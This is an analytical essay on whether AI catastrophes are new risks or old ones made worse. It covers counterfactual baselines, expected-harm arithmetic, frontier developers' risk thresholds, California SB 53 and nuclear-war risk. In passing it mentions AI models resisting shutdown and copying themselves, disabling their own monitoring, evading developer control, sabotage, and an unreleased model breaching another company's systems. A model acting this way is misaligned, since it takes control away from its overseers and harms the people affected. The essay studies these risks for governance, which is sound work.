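# Which AI catastrophes would be new, and which are old risks made worse

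## The counterfactual test and how to apply it

An AI catastrophe is an event or slow process in which artificial intelligence helps cause very many deaths or a lasting loss of people's ability to govern themselves. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets the threshold at harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Chin examines six kinds that researchers commonly discuss: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control over AI systems; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Some of these dangers already exist without advanced AI. Governments, for example, have been able to fight a nuclear war for more than seventy years. Others, such as losing control of an AI system, are impossible without AI. So for each scenario one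 can ask whether it could happen with existing technology and institutions but no advanced AI and, if it could, how much AI adds to the danger.

Researchers answer this differently. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI can magnify known dangers through documented effects, without any leap in capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) instead emphasizes that developers are pursuing unprecedented capabilities, whose risks may differ from those anyone anticipated. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different scenarios. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use both categories, with cyberattacks as a risk that AI exacerbates and "rogue AI" as a risk that it creates. Researchers still disagree about which scenario belongs in which category,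 and how much attention a danger deserves for being unprecedented.

### Three verdicts

Three verdicts work better than a simple split between old and new, because that split leaves out who is able to do the harm, which is often the whole issue for weapons and cyberattacks.

An amplified risk is an outcome that the same kind of actor could already cause, but that AI makes more likely, larger or faster. Similarly, swindlers sent begging letters by post before email let them send a million in an afternoon.

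A newly accessible risk is an outcome that some actors, usually states, could already cause, and that AI enables others to cause. Forging a banknote once took an engraver and a press, but the colour photocopier let an office clerk make a passable forgery.

A risk is new if AI is a necessary part of the outcome, so no actor could cause it by existing means. Mid-air collisions, for example, were a new risk when aircraft were invented.

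The same technology can create a new risk from some people and amplify an existing risk from others. For example, the photocopier only amplified the business of a professional counterfeiting gang that already had an engraver. The test also doesn't measure the size of a risk, so an amplified risk may be the largest on the list, while a new one may be tiny.

### Where the test comes from

The oldest precursor of the counterfactual test is the "but-for" test, which courts use to establish causation. Koessler and colleagues adapt it to AI by asking whether the harm would have occurred without the model. They add that causation alone is too broad a criterion, since a general-purpose technology contributes a little to an enormous number of harms, and they suggest that a rule might count only direct effects.

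The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) adds a second idea, the existential risk factor. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and the reference entry *Existential risk factor* defines a risk factor as something that increases the probability of such a catastrophe. Ord borrowed the idea from public health, where statisticians divide ill health by cause, such as cancer or heart attacks, but also estimate how much of it, across all causes, would disappear if nobody smoked. His main example is war between great powers. He put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and thought that removing great-power war might remove as much as a tenth of that risk, or roughly 1.7 percentage points, including cases where war would contribute to the catastrophe without directly causing it.

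AI can be a risk factor in this sense and matter a great deal without ever being the named cause of a disaster. Epidemiologists know that the shares of harm attributed to different factors can add up to more than the total. If an illness needed both smoking and asbestos, removing either would have prevented it, so it counts in full under each. Likewise, an estimate of "AI's share" of nuclear or biological risk measures how much of the risk would go away without AI, but other steps might remove that same risk.

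The framework that AI researchers now use most directly came out of a dispute over open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can run and alter them. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) defined marginal risk as the additional risk such models bring compared with existing technology, closed models or some other reference point. Their procedure for assessing it has six steps: identify the threat and the people behind it; describe the existing risk; describe the existing defences; look for evidence of added risk; consider how easily defenders could adapt; and state the uncertainties and assumptions. They applied it to seven earlier misuse studies and found six incomplete. They said this did not make the six studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to demonstrate an increased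 risk.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged it low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good automated tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for sexual images made of real people without their consent, an old harm that AI has made much worse. Photoshop had long made such images possible, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them with cruder techniques. But open models let people without skill target a specific person, using hardware as modest as a phone, and plausible defences were hard to find.

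The finding on vulnerabilities is now out of date. By July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues could cite, in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a system of AI agents with 203 confirmed discoveries of previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Findings of this kind should therefore state when they were made. The habit that Kapoor and colleagues criticised is still common. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

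### The steps in order

For catastrophes the procedure can take this form:

1. State the outcome, the actor, the scale and the cost.
2. Choose the baseline.
3. List the ingredients without which the outcome cannot happen.
4. Find the ingredient that is missing in a world without AI.
5. Ask whether AI supplies it.
6. Subtract what AI adds to defence.

The wording of the outcome can decide the verdict before anyone looks at the evidence. A mid-air collision is not new if it is described as "two hundred travellers die", since shipwrecks did that centuries ago, but every crash of a new aircraft model is unprecedented if the description includes the make. A useful description specifies the harm people would want to prevent, with a number attached, and who causes it or, for an accident, the setting in which it arises. Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers lump together cyber threats that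 need separate analysis, such as writing malware and discovering vulnerabilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) avoids this by fixing an actor, a target and a method for each scenario, such as an organised group that extorts a small firm by breaking in through a public-facing application. The description also needs to include the time and money required, because an outcome that a government could achieve with ten years and a billion dollars is different from one that a student could achieve over a summer.

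A baseline is the world used for comparison. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several in current use: human performance on the task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) reduces the choice to a pre-AI baseline, which leaves out modern AI, or a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers often don't make clear which they mean, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds the same inconsistency across the field. Older safety disciplines had less need to choose, because they compare the risk before safety measures with the risk that remains afterward.

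Whether a catastrophe is new should be judged against a pre-AI baseline, because a post-AI baseline would count a danger that last year's models created as old. The but-for rule has a similar problem when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. Neither fire seems to be the cause, because the house would have burned without the first and also without the second. The same problem arises with rival AI models, since an attacker who lost access to one could turn to another. The comparison world should therefore exclude advanced AI as a whole, rather than one model at a time.

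A post-AI baseline is still useful to a company that wants to know what one more release would change, but it rises as models accumulate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "slippery slope". The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* goes further and dismisses the whole idea of marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. That objection has force against comparisons with other developers' models, but much less against comparisons with a pre-AI baseline, which count all the risk that AI has added.

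Analysts usually use a past date to represent the pre-AI world; one of OpenAI's thresholds uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. This is convenient but slightly wrong. If DNA synthesis has become cheaper since then for reasons unconnected with AI, a comparison with 2021 attributes that change to AI as well. The right baseline is today's world without advanced AI, which nobody can observe, so analysts have to construct it and justify their construction. They also have to define the world with AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* assumes that every threat actor in a scenario makes full use of AI, which suits a worst-case estimate better than a forecast of next year.

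Once the comparison is fixed, the next step is to identify the missing ingredient, which is the skill, labour, cooperation, material or speed whose absence has so far prevented the catastrophe. The clerk who wanted to forge banknotes could buy paper and find shops to spend the notes in, but lacked the engraver's skill. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and label each with its main barrier. For example, the barrier to choosing an agent is information, the barriers to acquiring it are physical materials and screening, and the barrier to preparing it is tacit knowledge (the hands-on skill that people do not pick up from text). A list like this shows at which stages help would matter.

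The search covers both technical feasibility, which is whether existing tools would suffice in willing hands, and institutional feasibility, which is whether people and laws would let it happen. Two keyholders could empty a bank vault on any evening, but one would probably refuse, and the police would come. Similarly, the tools for some catastrophes have existed for decades, but too few people have been ready to carry out the order. An AI system that does the work of the person who would have refused can make such a catastrophe feasible without any new weapon, and an analysis limited to weapons and technical skill would miss this.

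Experiments can partly answer whether AI supplies the missing ingredient. Raman and colleagues describe studies that measure uplift, which is how much better people perform with AI than without it. For biological and cyber risks, the baseline is usually what an internet search provides. They add that if the confidence interval overlaps the intolerable level of uplift, testers need a larger sample before they can call the model safe.

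Leaving out the comparison group is a worse mistake than using a small sample. A companion article to the open-model framework, published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, called one MIT study a cautionary tale because it made no comparison with closed models or web search. As the framework paper explains, an open language model can produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information is on the internet, and information may not have been the main barrier. Two studies available in early 2024 had found that language models gave no significant advantage over internet access. Those results concern the models of that time, but any model's help with a step that was never the obstacle changes little.

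The next step is to account for defence. The photocopier helped forgers, but banks and manufacturers responded with security features that copy badly and machines that recognise banknotes and will not copy them. Similarly, AI that finds a flaw in a program can help the program's owner repair it. Many estimates omit this step because it is hard. Anterola and colleagues set the defensive benefit to zero in their cyber model and call the result gross harm. When they assumed instead that AI-assisted defence prevents three quarters of the harm from common attacks such as phishing, their total fell by more than half. Defence does not always cancel offence, though. A company that is slow to install a patch can be attacked before it does, and vaccinating a population takes time.

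Completing these steps establishes what is possible and for whom, but not how likely it is. "It could happen without AI" may describe something that people expect within the decade or something that nobody expects to see, and distinguishing these cases requires numerical estimates of likelihood. Other industries have to regulate by likelihood. Aircraft, for example, can fail in ways that make continued safe flight impossible, and the American aviation standard that Koessler and colleagues cite requires the probability of such failures to stay below one in a billion per flight-hour.

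### Expected harm

Anterola and colleagues give a formula for the numbers. For one route to a catastrophe,

expected harm per year = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts or opportunities per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm that a success does, in a unit fixed beforehand such as deaths or dollars. The contribution of AI is the difference between two worlds, added up over all the routes:

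added harm = sum over routes of [(N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)]

AI can change any of the terms. If it doubles the number of attempts and makes each one 1.5 times as likely to succeed, expected harm triples, even though a successful attack does no more harm than before. AI used for defence can lower any of the terms.

The probability of success usually hides a chain. When an attack needs several steps and every one of them has to work, the chance of the whole is the product

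P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each p is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones succeeded. Five steps at 50 percent each give an overall chance of about 3 percent. If AI makes one of them certain, the figure doubles to about 6 percent. Now suppose that four steps are certain and the fifth succeeds one time in a thousand. The attack succeeds one time in a thousand, and improving the other four is no longer possible or relevant. This is the arithmetic behind the search for a missing ingredient: the weakest step caps the product, and AI matters most where it raises that step.

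Multiplying the probabilities of the steps understates the risk when a step can be completed in more than one way. If an attacker can get in either by phishing or through a software flaw, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7), or 51 percent. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model which combines several ways of acquiring a pathogen into one small number will understate the danger. An analyst who has shown that one route is closed still has to look for others.

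The verdict depends on the value of the term without AI. If it is already above zero for the actor in question, the risk is amplified. If it is zero or close to it for that actor but above zero for someone else, typically a government, the risk is newly accessible. If it is zero for everyone, the risk is new.

Whether a risk is new indicates little about its size. In an invented example, disasters A and B would each kill 10 million people. Without AI, A has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, which is 100,000 expected deaths a year. With AI, the chance is 1.5 percent. B cannot happen without AI, and with AI its chance is 0.1 percent a year. AI therefore adds 50,000 expected deaths a year from A (0.005 × 10 million) and 10,000 from B, so the old risk accounts for five times as much of the added harm as the new one.

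The same figures look different as percentages of the baseline. A has grown by half, but B's increase can't be expressed as a percentage because it started from zero. Koessler and colleagues warn against relative figures because a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks. A headline that AI has "created an entirely new way for millions to die" would be true of B but would leave out A's larger increase. Where to spend the next pound on prevention is a separate question, since one of the two may be much cheaper to reduce.

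### Scenarios without a track record

The example took its probabilities as given. That may be fair for A if A has happened before or has come close. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds its baselines from historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, then has experts in the field review each scenario. It also notes that there is no such baseline for loss-of-control scenarios, in which AI systems act against the intentions of those responsible for them and nobody can readily stop or correct them.

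That gap removes most of the advantage of measuring marginal risk. Williams and colleagues explain that the absolute risk of catastrophes is hard to quantify because they are rare, depend on context and leave little evidence, whereas a comparison can be informative even when both absolute levels are uncertain. But a new risk has a baseline of zero, so its marginal risk equals its absolute risk and is just as hard to measure. Kapoor and colleagues limited their framework accordingly. It does not account for dangers of which people have no prior understanding, and they set aside scenarios of AI takeover.

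The absence of past cases is weak evidence here. If the chance of an event is the same every year, eighty years without one rule out, at 95 percent confidence, annual chances above about 3.7 percent, while three years rule out only those above about 63 percent. Even that weak limit assumes a constant chance, which is unrealistic for a technology whose abilities change within months.

This kind of uncertainty can reverse the ranking of A and B. Suppose analysts are 90 percent confident in the figure of 0.1 percent for B, and think there is a 10 percent chance that the true figure is 5 percent. The average is then 0.59 percent, and B adds 59,000 expected deaths a year, more than A. But there is no record against which to check the 10 percent, so someone who wanted a different ranking could get it by choosing 1 percent instead. Koessler and colleagues conclude that estimates of AI risk are not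 yet reliable enough to settle decisions by themselves, and should inform them alongside other considerations.

Individual steps are easier to examine than the whole chain of events. For each scenario, Chin writes out a path from hazard to event to consequence and compares it with the closest historical precedent to see where the two differ. This produces a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a harm would come about and what defences it would face. A threat model can guide tests even when nobody can estimate the probability of the complete chain. Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting data on near misses and small-scale harms as well. If an AI system disables its own monitoring during a laboratory test, its developers learn that this step is possible, even though nobody has died.

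## Company rules and a California law that already use the test

Several large AI developers publish rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need special protection, and some of these rules contain a counterfactual test. The clearest case is the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses to choose which abilities of its models to watch most closely. Version 2, from April 2025, lists three: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. Five months later, California enacted a law that contains a narrower form of the test.

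### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: testers have, or can build, tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a believable threat model ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
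4. Net new: nobody can currently bring about the outcome "as described" without frontier AI (the most capable models), using tools such as those of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to undo it.

"Net new" is the counterfactual test, and how broad it is depends on the words "as described". OpenAI explains in brackets that these cover the scale of the outcome, the actor and the cost. A change in any one of them is enough. Suppose that in 2021 a foreign intelligence service could have shut down one country's payment system with forty specialists and two years of work. If AI lets a gang of three do it, the outcome is net new because the actor has changed. It is also net new if AI lets the same service shut down ten countries' systems at once, because the scale has changed, or shut down the same system in the same way for half the money,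 because the cost has changed.

The gang's attack is a newly accessible risk, and the intelligence service's attacks are amplified risks. None of these attacks is strictly new, because a government could already shut down a payment system.

OpenAI sets no minimum for the saving either. The criterion, read literally, would include an attack that AI makes 1 percent cheaper. The company probably doesn't read it that way, since its thresholds require a meaningful or significant increase in risk. Still, the criterion excludes little beyond cases where the same person could have done the same thing in 2021, as cheaply and on the same scale, such as when a model repeats instructions that anyone could already find and follow.

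Counting cost makes sense because more people attempt an attack when it becomes cheap, which raises expected harm. But the label "net new" could easily lead readers to think that OpenAI ignores old dangers that AI makes worse, when much of what it tracks is of that kind.

The other criteria exclude more. Version 1 of the framework tracked persuasion, but OpenAI dropped it from version 2, saying its risks did not fit the definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that argument "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He pointed to the most dangerous level in version 1, which described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interest. A model that could do that to millions of people would surely be capable of severe harm, so the dispute is about whether such a model is plausible.

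OpenAI also keeps a lower group of "Research Categories" for dangers it wants to study but does not yet track. One is a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. This danger is as new as any on the list, since no earlier technology could do this on its own initiative, but OpenAI doesn't track it because it considers the threat model too immature. The last criterion also excludes slow harms that people could still reverse, however new they are.

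### High and Critical

OpenAI separates old from new more sharply in the two thresholds it sets for each tracked ability. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm. It is "Critical" if it presents a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new route with "no ready precedent".

In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what unlimited access to 2021's tools would provide. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a novel agent comparable to those in the US government's most dangerous class, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a regulated or novel agent from start to finish without human involvement.

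In cybersecurity, High means the model removes bottlenecks that have limited the scale of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or can devise and carry out novel attacks given only a general goal. OpenAI announced its first Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), for the cyber abilities of the model Astra.

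A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and version 2 commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. OpenAI therefore imposes stricter requirements on itself when a model creates a new way for disaster to happen than when it makes an existing risk worse.

Lack of preparation is a better reason for the stricter rule than the size of the harm, because a new danger need not be a larger one. Doctors and police have some experience with known biological agents, whereas OpenAI expects few defences to be available against a novel one. Size is still part of the reason, since OpenAI associates High in biology with more frequent terrorist attacks using known agents, and Critical with possibly millions of deaths.

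"Critical" also doesn't quite mean new. A government laboratory with enough specialists might develop a novel agent without AI. If so, a model that lets a single expert do it makes the risk newly accessible. A machine that completes the whole process without a person is a better example of a new route.

For AI research, OpenAI compares models with a 2024 baseline instead of a world without AI. A model reaches High if its help is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. One way to reach Critical is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months.

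Version 2 may not last much longer. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used version 2's thresholds to rate Astra, and it does not appear to have published a successor since. OpenAI also measures a model's help to novices against the tools of 2021 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union.

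### Two other ways of drawing the line

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the rules of Google's AI laboratory, uses a simpler comparison. A model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if the help it gives people with low to medium resources results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote defines "additional" as compared with a world without generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). The same baseline applies to cyberattacks and to harmful manipulation, which is similar to the persuasion risk that OpenAI dropped.

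Under this wording, an amplified risk counts as fully as a new one. The test is how much harm AI adds, which is a better guide to danger than whether an attack has become slightly cheaper. It also avoids the distortions of using a fixed baseline date such as 2021, but it requires a comparison with a world that nobody can observe.

The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes closest to naming a missing ingredient. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is a model that can stand in for "the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier". The policy considers a team of attackers with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be capable of consequences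 at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

Anthropic defines "otherwise" in a footnote as in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Its comparison world therefore includes early chatbots, while OpenAI's does not, so Anthropic's measurement excludes any help those chatbots gave. In biology the difference may be small, since early chatbots seem to have added little. But the choice of year matters more if companies keep moving it. If Anthropic changed 2023 to 2026, its measurement would also exclude everything that AI had added in between. For weapons that are not novel, Anthropic names no comparison year and asks only whether the model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training.

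For AI systems that act against their operators, neither company compares the model with a world without AI. The comparison would add nothing, because without AI this risk is zero. A model reaches Google DeepMind's first threshold when it is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Anthropic's threshold covers systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

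Thresholds for automated AI research do need a comparison, and both companies use the speed of past progress. One of Anthropic's triggers is met if progress becomes twice as fast and AI's own contribution could plausibly explain much of the increase. The company means two years' progress in one, so if the usual gain is ninefold a year, the doubled speed would give an 81-fold gain in a year.

### What California's law leaves out

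California's Senate Bill 53, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of these developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law doesn't set a level of risk at which a company must withhold a model. Its definition of catastrophic risk determines what companies have to assess and disclose.

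The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy in a public archive of AI policy documents, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident. These figures are far below OpenAI's thousands of casualties and hundreds of billions of dollars. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

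- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The Legislature then excluded information that a model outputs if the public can already get it "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose model of the kind used in chatbots. The Legislature also excluded lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

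The exclusion for public information removes some cases of misuse. If a model explains how a nerve agent affects the body, and a chemistry textbook contains much the same explanation, the risk from that answer doesn't count. But if a novice describes a failed experiment and the model works out what went wrong, the risk can still count, because that advice isn't publicly available in a similar form. This distinction is sensible because a novice is more likely to lack hands-on advice than textbook facts.

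Intermediate cases are harder, such as when a technical journal contains a method that only a specialist could follow and a model explains it clearly enough for a student. OpenAI could easily call the outcome net new, because a student can now use the method. But California's exclusion depends on whether the information is public, not on who could use it. A court would have to decide whether the model's plain-language explanation is "substantially similar" to a paper the student couldn't have understood.

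Autonomous cyberattacks stay inside the definition because the exclusion covers information, while this part of the definition concerns conduct. For example, an unsupervised AI agent could break into a water company's computers using attack code that has been on public websites for years. Although the code was public, the agent would still have to find the target, run the code and respond to what happened. It also doesn't matter under the law that human hackers could have carried out the same attack. The Legislature applied the counterfactual test to what a model tells people, but not to what a model does by itself. Evasion of control stays inside the definition for the same reason, and comparing it with public information would make no sense.

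If criminals direct a model through every step of an attack on the water company, the cyberattack clause doesn't apply, because the model has meaningful human oversight. This is true even if the attack does the same damage as the unsupervised one. But OpenAI's cyber thresholds cover models that help people attack as well as models that attack alone.

The law requires more on loss of control than OpenAI's own framework did. The Preparedness Framework had left several loss-of-control dangers in its research category, but the company's legal compliance document sets three levels for them, based on how independently a model can work and how well it can evade monitoring. OpenAI describes these levels as exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

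The Legislature credits an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, with sound principles for policy in this field. The group's report advised the state to centre policy on marginal risk, which leaves open what to compare a model with. For information that a model outputs, the Legislature settled this with the words "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't defend its product by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

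The protection is incomplete because a website where someone posts a chatbot's answer is arguably a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion could therefore grow as AI-written text spreads online.

### A baseline that rises with each release

The company rules do take rivals' models into account. When OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. Google DeepMind reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, the marginal risk of releasing its own is "likely low". Both companies use a baseline from before modern AI to decide whether an ability is dangerous, but may use a later one to decide what to do about it. A single company's rules can therefore contain both of the baselines that *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates.

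The main objection is that if each developer compares its new model with those already on the market, each increase in risk can look small while the total grows. Suppose that companies treat any increase below 10 percent as negligible, and that each new model raises the yearly chance of some attack by 9 percent over what existing models already allow. Every model would pass, yet the chance would more than double after nine releases and reach 5.6 times its starting level after twenty. Developers would see this growth if they compared each model with the world before AI instead of with the latest models.

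OpenAI has tried to guard against this. It allows itself to relax its safeguards in response to a rival only if it can rigorously confirm that the rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must then judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, to avoid what it calls "a race to the bottom". This last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but the least careful developer still sets the minimum, which falls if a new company arrives with weaker safeguards.

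The condition about overall risk is the important one, and it is harder to meet than it looks. Williams and colleagues studied how companies compare their risks with competitors'. Such a comparison can justify weaker safeguards only if the new release leaves total risk unchanged, which happens only under particular conditions.

The comparison with a rival's model holds only if the people who would misuse the new model are able and willing to use the rival's instead, and the new one is no better for their purpose. If the new model is cheaper or easier to use, it may attract people who would not have tried before. The rival's model must also stay available for misuse. If its developer repairs the safeguards a month later, the new model becomes the easier one to misuse. The comparison is therefore more reliable with an open model, whose published weights nobody can recall, than with an online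 service, which its owner can change at any time.

The two models must also have the same weaknesses. Suppose each service has a 10 percent chance of letting a particular attacker through. If the failures are independent, an attacker who can try both has a 19 percent chance, so the second service adds risk even though it is no worse than the first. Other developers must also not respond by weakening their own protections, because the release would then raise total risk indirectly, even if its own users caused no harm.

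None of this reasoning works for AI systems that act against their operators. Refusing an attacker can be pointless if a rival's model will help them instead, but if a company's own system sabotages its work, a worse system elsewhere doesn't undo the damage. Google DeepMind's rules fit this distinction. They include rivals' models among the factors for judging safeguards against misuse, but not in the corresponding list for misalignment, the company's term for AI systems having aims that their developers did not intend.

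Defenders of the comparison reply that rules that ignore other available AI models burden products that add no danger. Suppose a small firm releases a model with modest knowledge of biology when thousands of people have already downloaded a stronger one. Requiring expensive safeguards on the small firm's model would raise its price for honest customers and prevent almost no harm, because an attacker would use the stronger model.

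Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk of its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did, but it has since dropped that unconditional commitment. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, so the argument is a forecast. It may be right, but it comes from a company that would lose business by pausing.

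The reply is persuasive about what to ask of a single product, but it doesn't show that the total risk is acceptable. A company could satisfy every comparison with its rivals while the industry became steadily more dangerous. Reporting overall as well as marginal risk helps. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now commits to publishing a report on both every three to six months. But a company that finds the overall risk too high can change only its own contribution. Anthropic recommends that third parties judge the safety of all the leading developers, probably backed by national regulation. A regulator with that power could measure the whole industry against a world without AI, and use comparisons between rivals only to decide which companies should do more.

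## Nuclear war and other hazards that need no AI

Nuclear war is the clearest case of a catastrophe that people can cause without AI. Governments already have the warheads, the missiles to deliver them and the crews to launch them. If AI makes such a war more likely, it worsens an existing risk, and even a small increase matters because so many lives are at stake.

### The weapons and what restrains them

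SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that nine states had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles for potential use. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts that at roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Russia and the United States hold about 83 percent of the usable warheads and nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles kept at high alert. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, so leaders who believe an attack has begun have only minutes to decide whether to fire back before it lands.

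Governments rely on deterrence, launch procedures and hotlines to prevent a nuclear war. Deterrence works because a state that attacks expects devastating retaliation, but it doesn't restrain a leader who wrongly thinks the other side has already fired. Launch procedures divide the work among several people so that one rogue officer can't start a war, although in the United States the president alone can give the order. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 because their messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis a year earlier.

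That mistake nearly happened on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the attack was real. He doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing, so he reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. His superiors might have waited for radar confirmation, so nobody knows how close the world came to war. But no procedure required Petrov to be sceptical, and another officer might have passed the warning on.

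There were other close calls. In 1962 the captain of a Soviet submarine wrongly believed that war had broken out, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of firing a nuclear torpedo. In 1979 American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into them. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that the great powers avoided war during the Cold War by successfully managing a constantly high risk, not because the risk was low. They credit communication between the two sides, having hours to decide, and a shared understanding of which acts would bring nuclear retaliation.

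Some of these restraints are weakening for reasons unrelated to AI. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, though both countries then took steps to avoid escalation. An estimate of how much AI adds to the risk of nuclear war has to exclude the risk these changes would have added without it.

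### How AI could make a nuclear war more likely

The most discussed way AI could make nuclear war more likely is by leaving leaders less time to decide. Armed forces want AI because it can sort intelligence and propose responses faster than a human staff, and a government whose rival decides in minutes may feel that it must do the same. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that if the Americans had had to decide within a day, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

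Kennedy's testimony is good evidence that time mattered in 1962, but it doesn't show that AI will reduce the time leaders have to decide. AI doesn't make missiles fly faster. If software analyses a warning in one minute instead of ten, a president could spend the other nine thinking. The danger is that governments will instead act sooner, or let the software act.

AI could either cause or prevent false alarms in nuclear warning systems. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and that a warning system detects nearly every attack but also raises a false alarm about once in 10,000 days. Only about 1 percent of its alarms are real. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, that share rises to only about 9 percent. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on how officers respond. If they trust the better system so much that they become twenty times as likely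 to act on a false alarm, the chance of war by mistake doubles.

AI changes how likely a nuclear war is, but not how large it would be. The evidence comes mainly from older technology, such as the computers that gave a false alarm in 1979 and the satellites that gave one in 1983. It shows that warning systems fail in ways their designers didn't expect, and that people have caught the errors so far.

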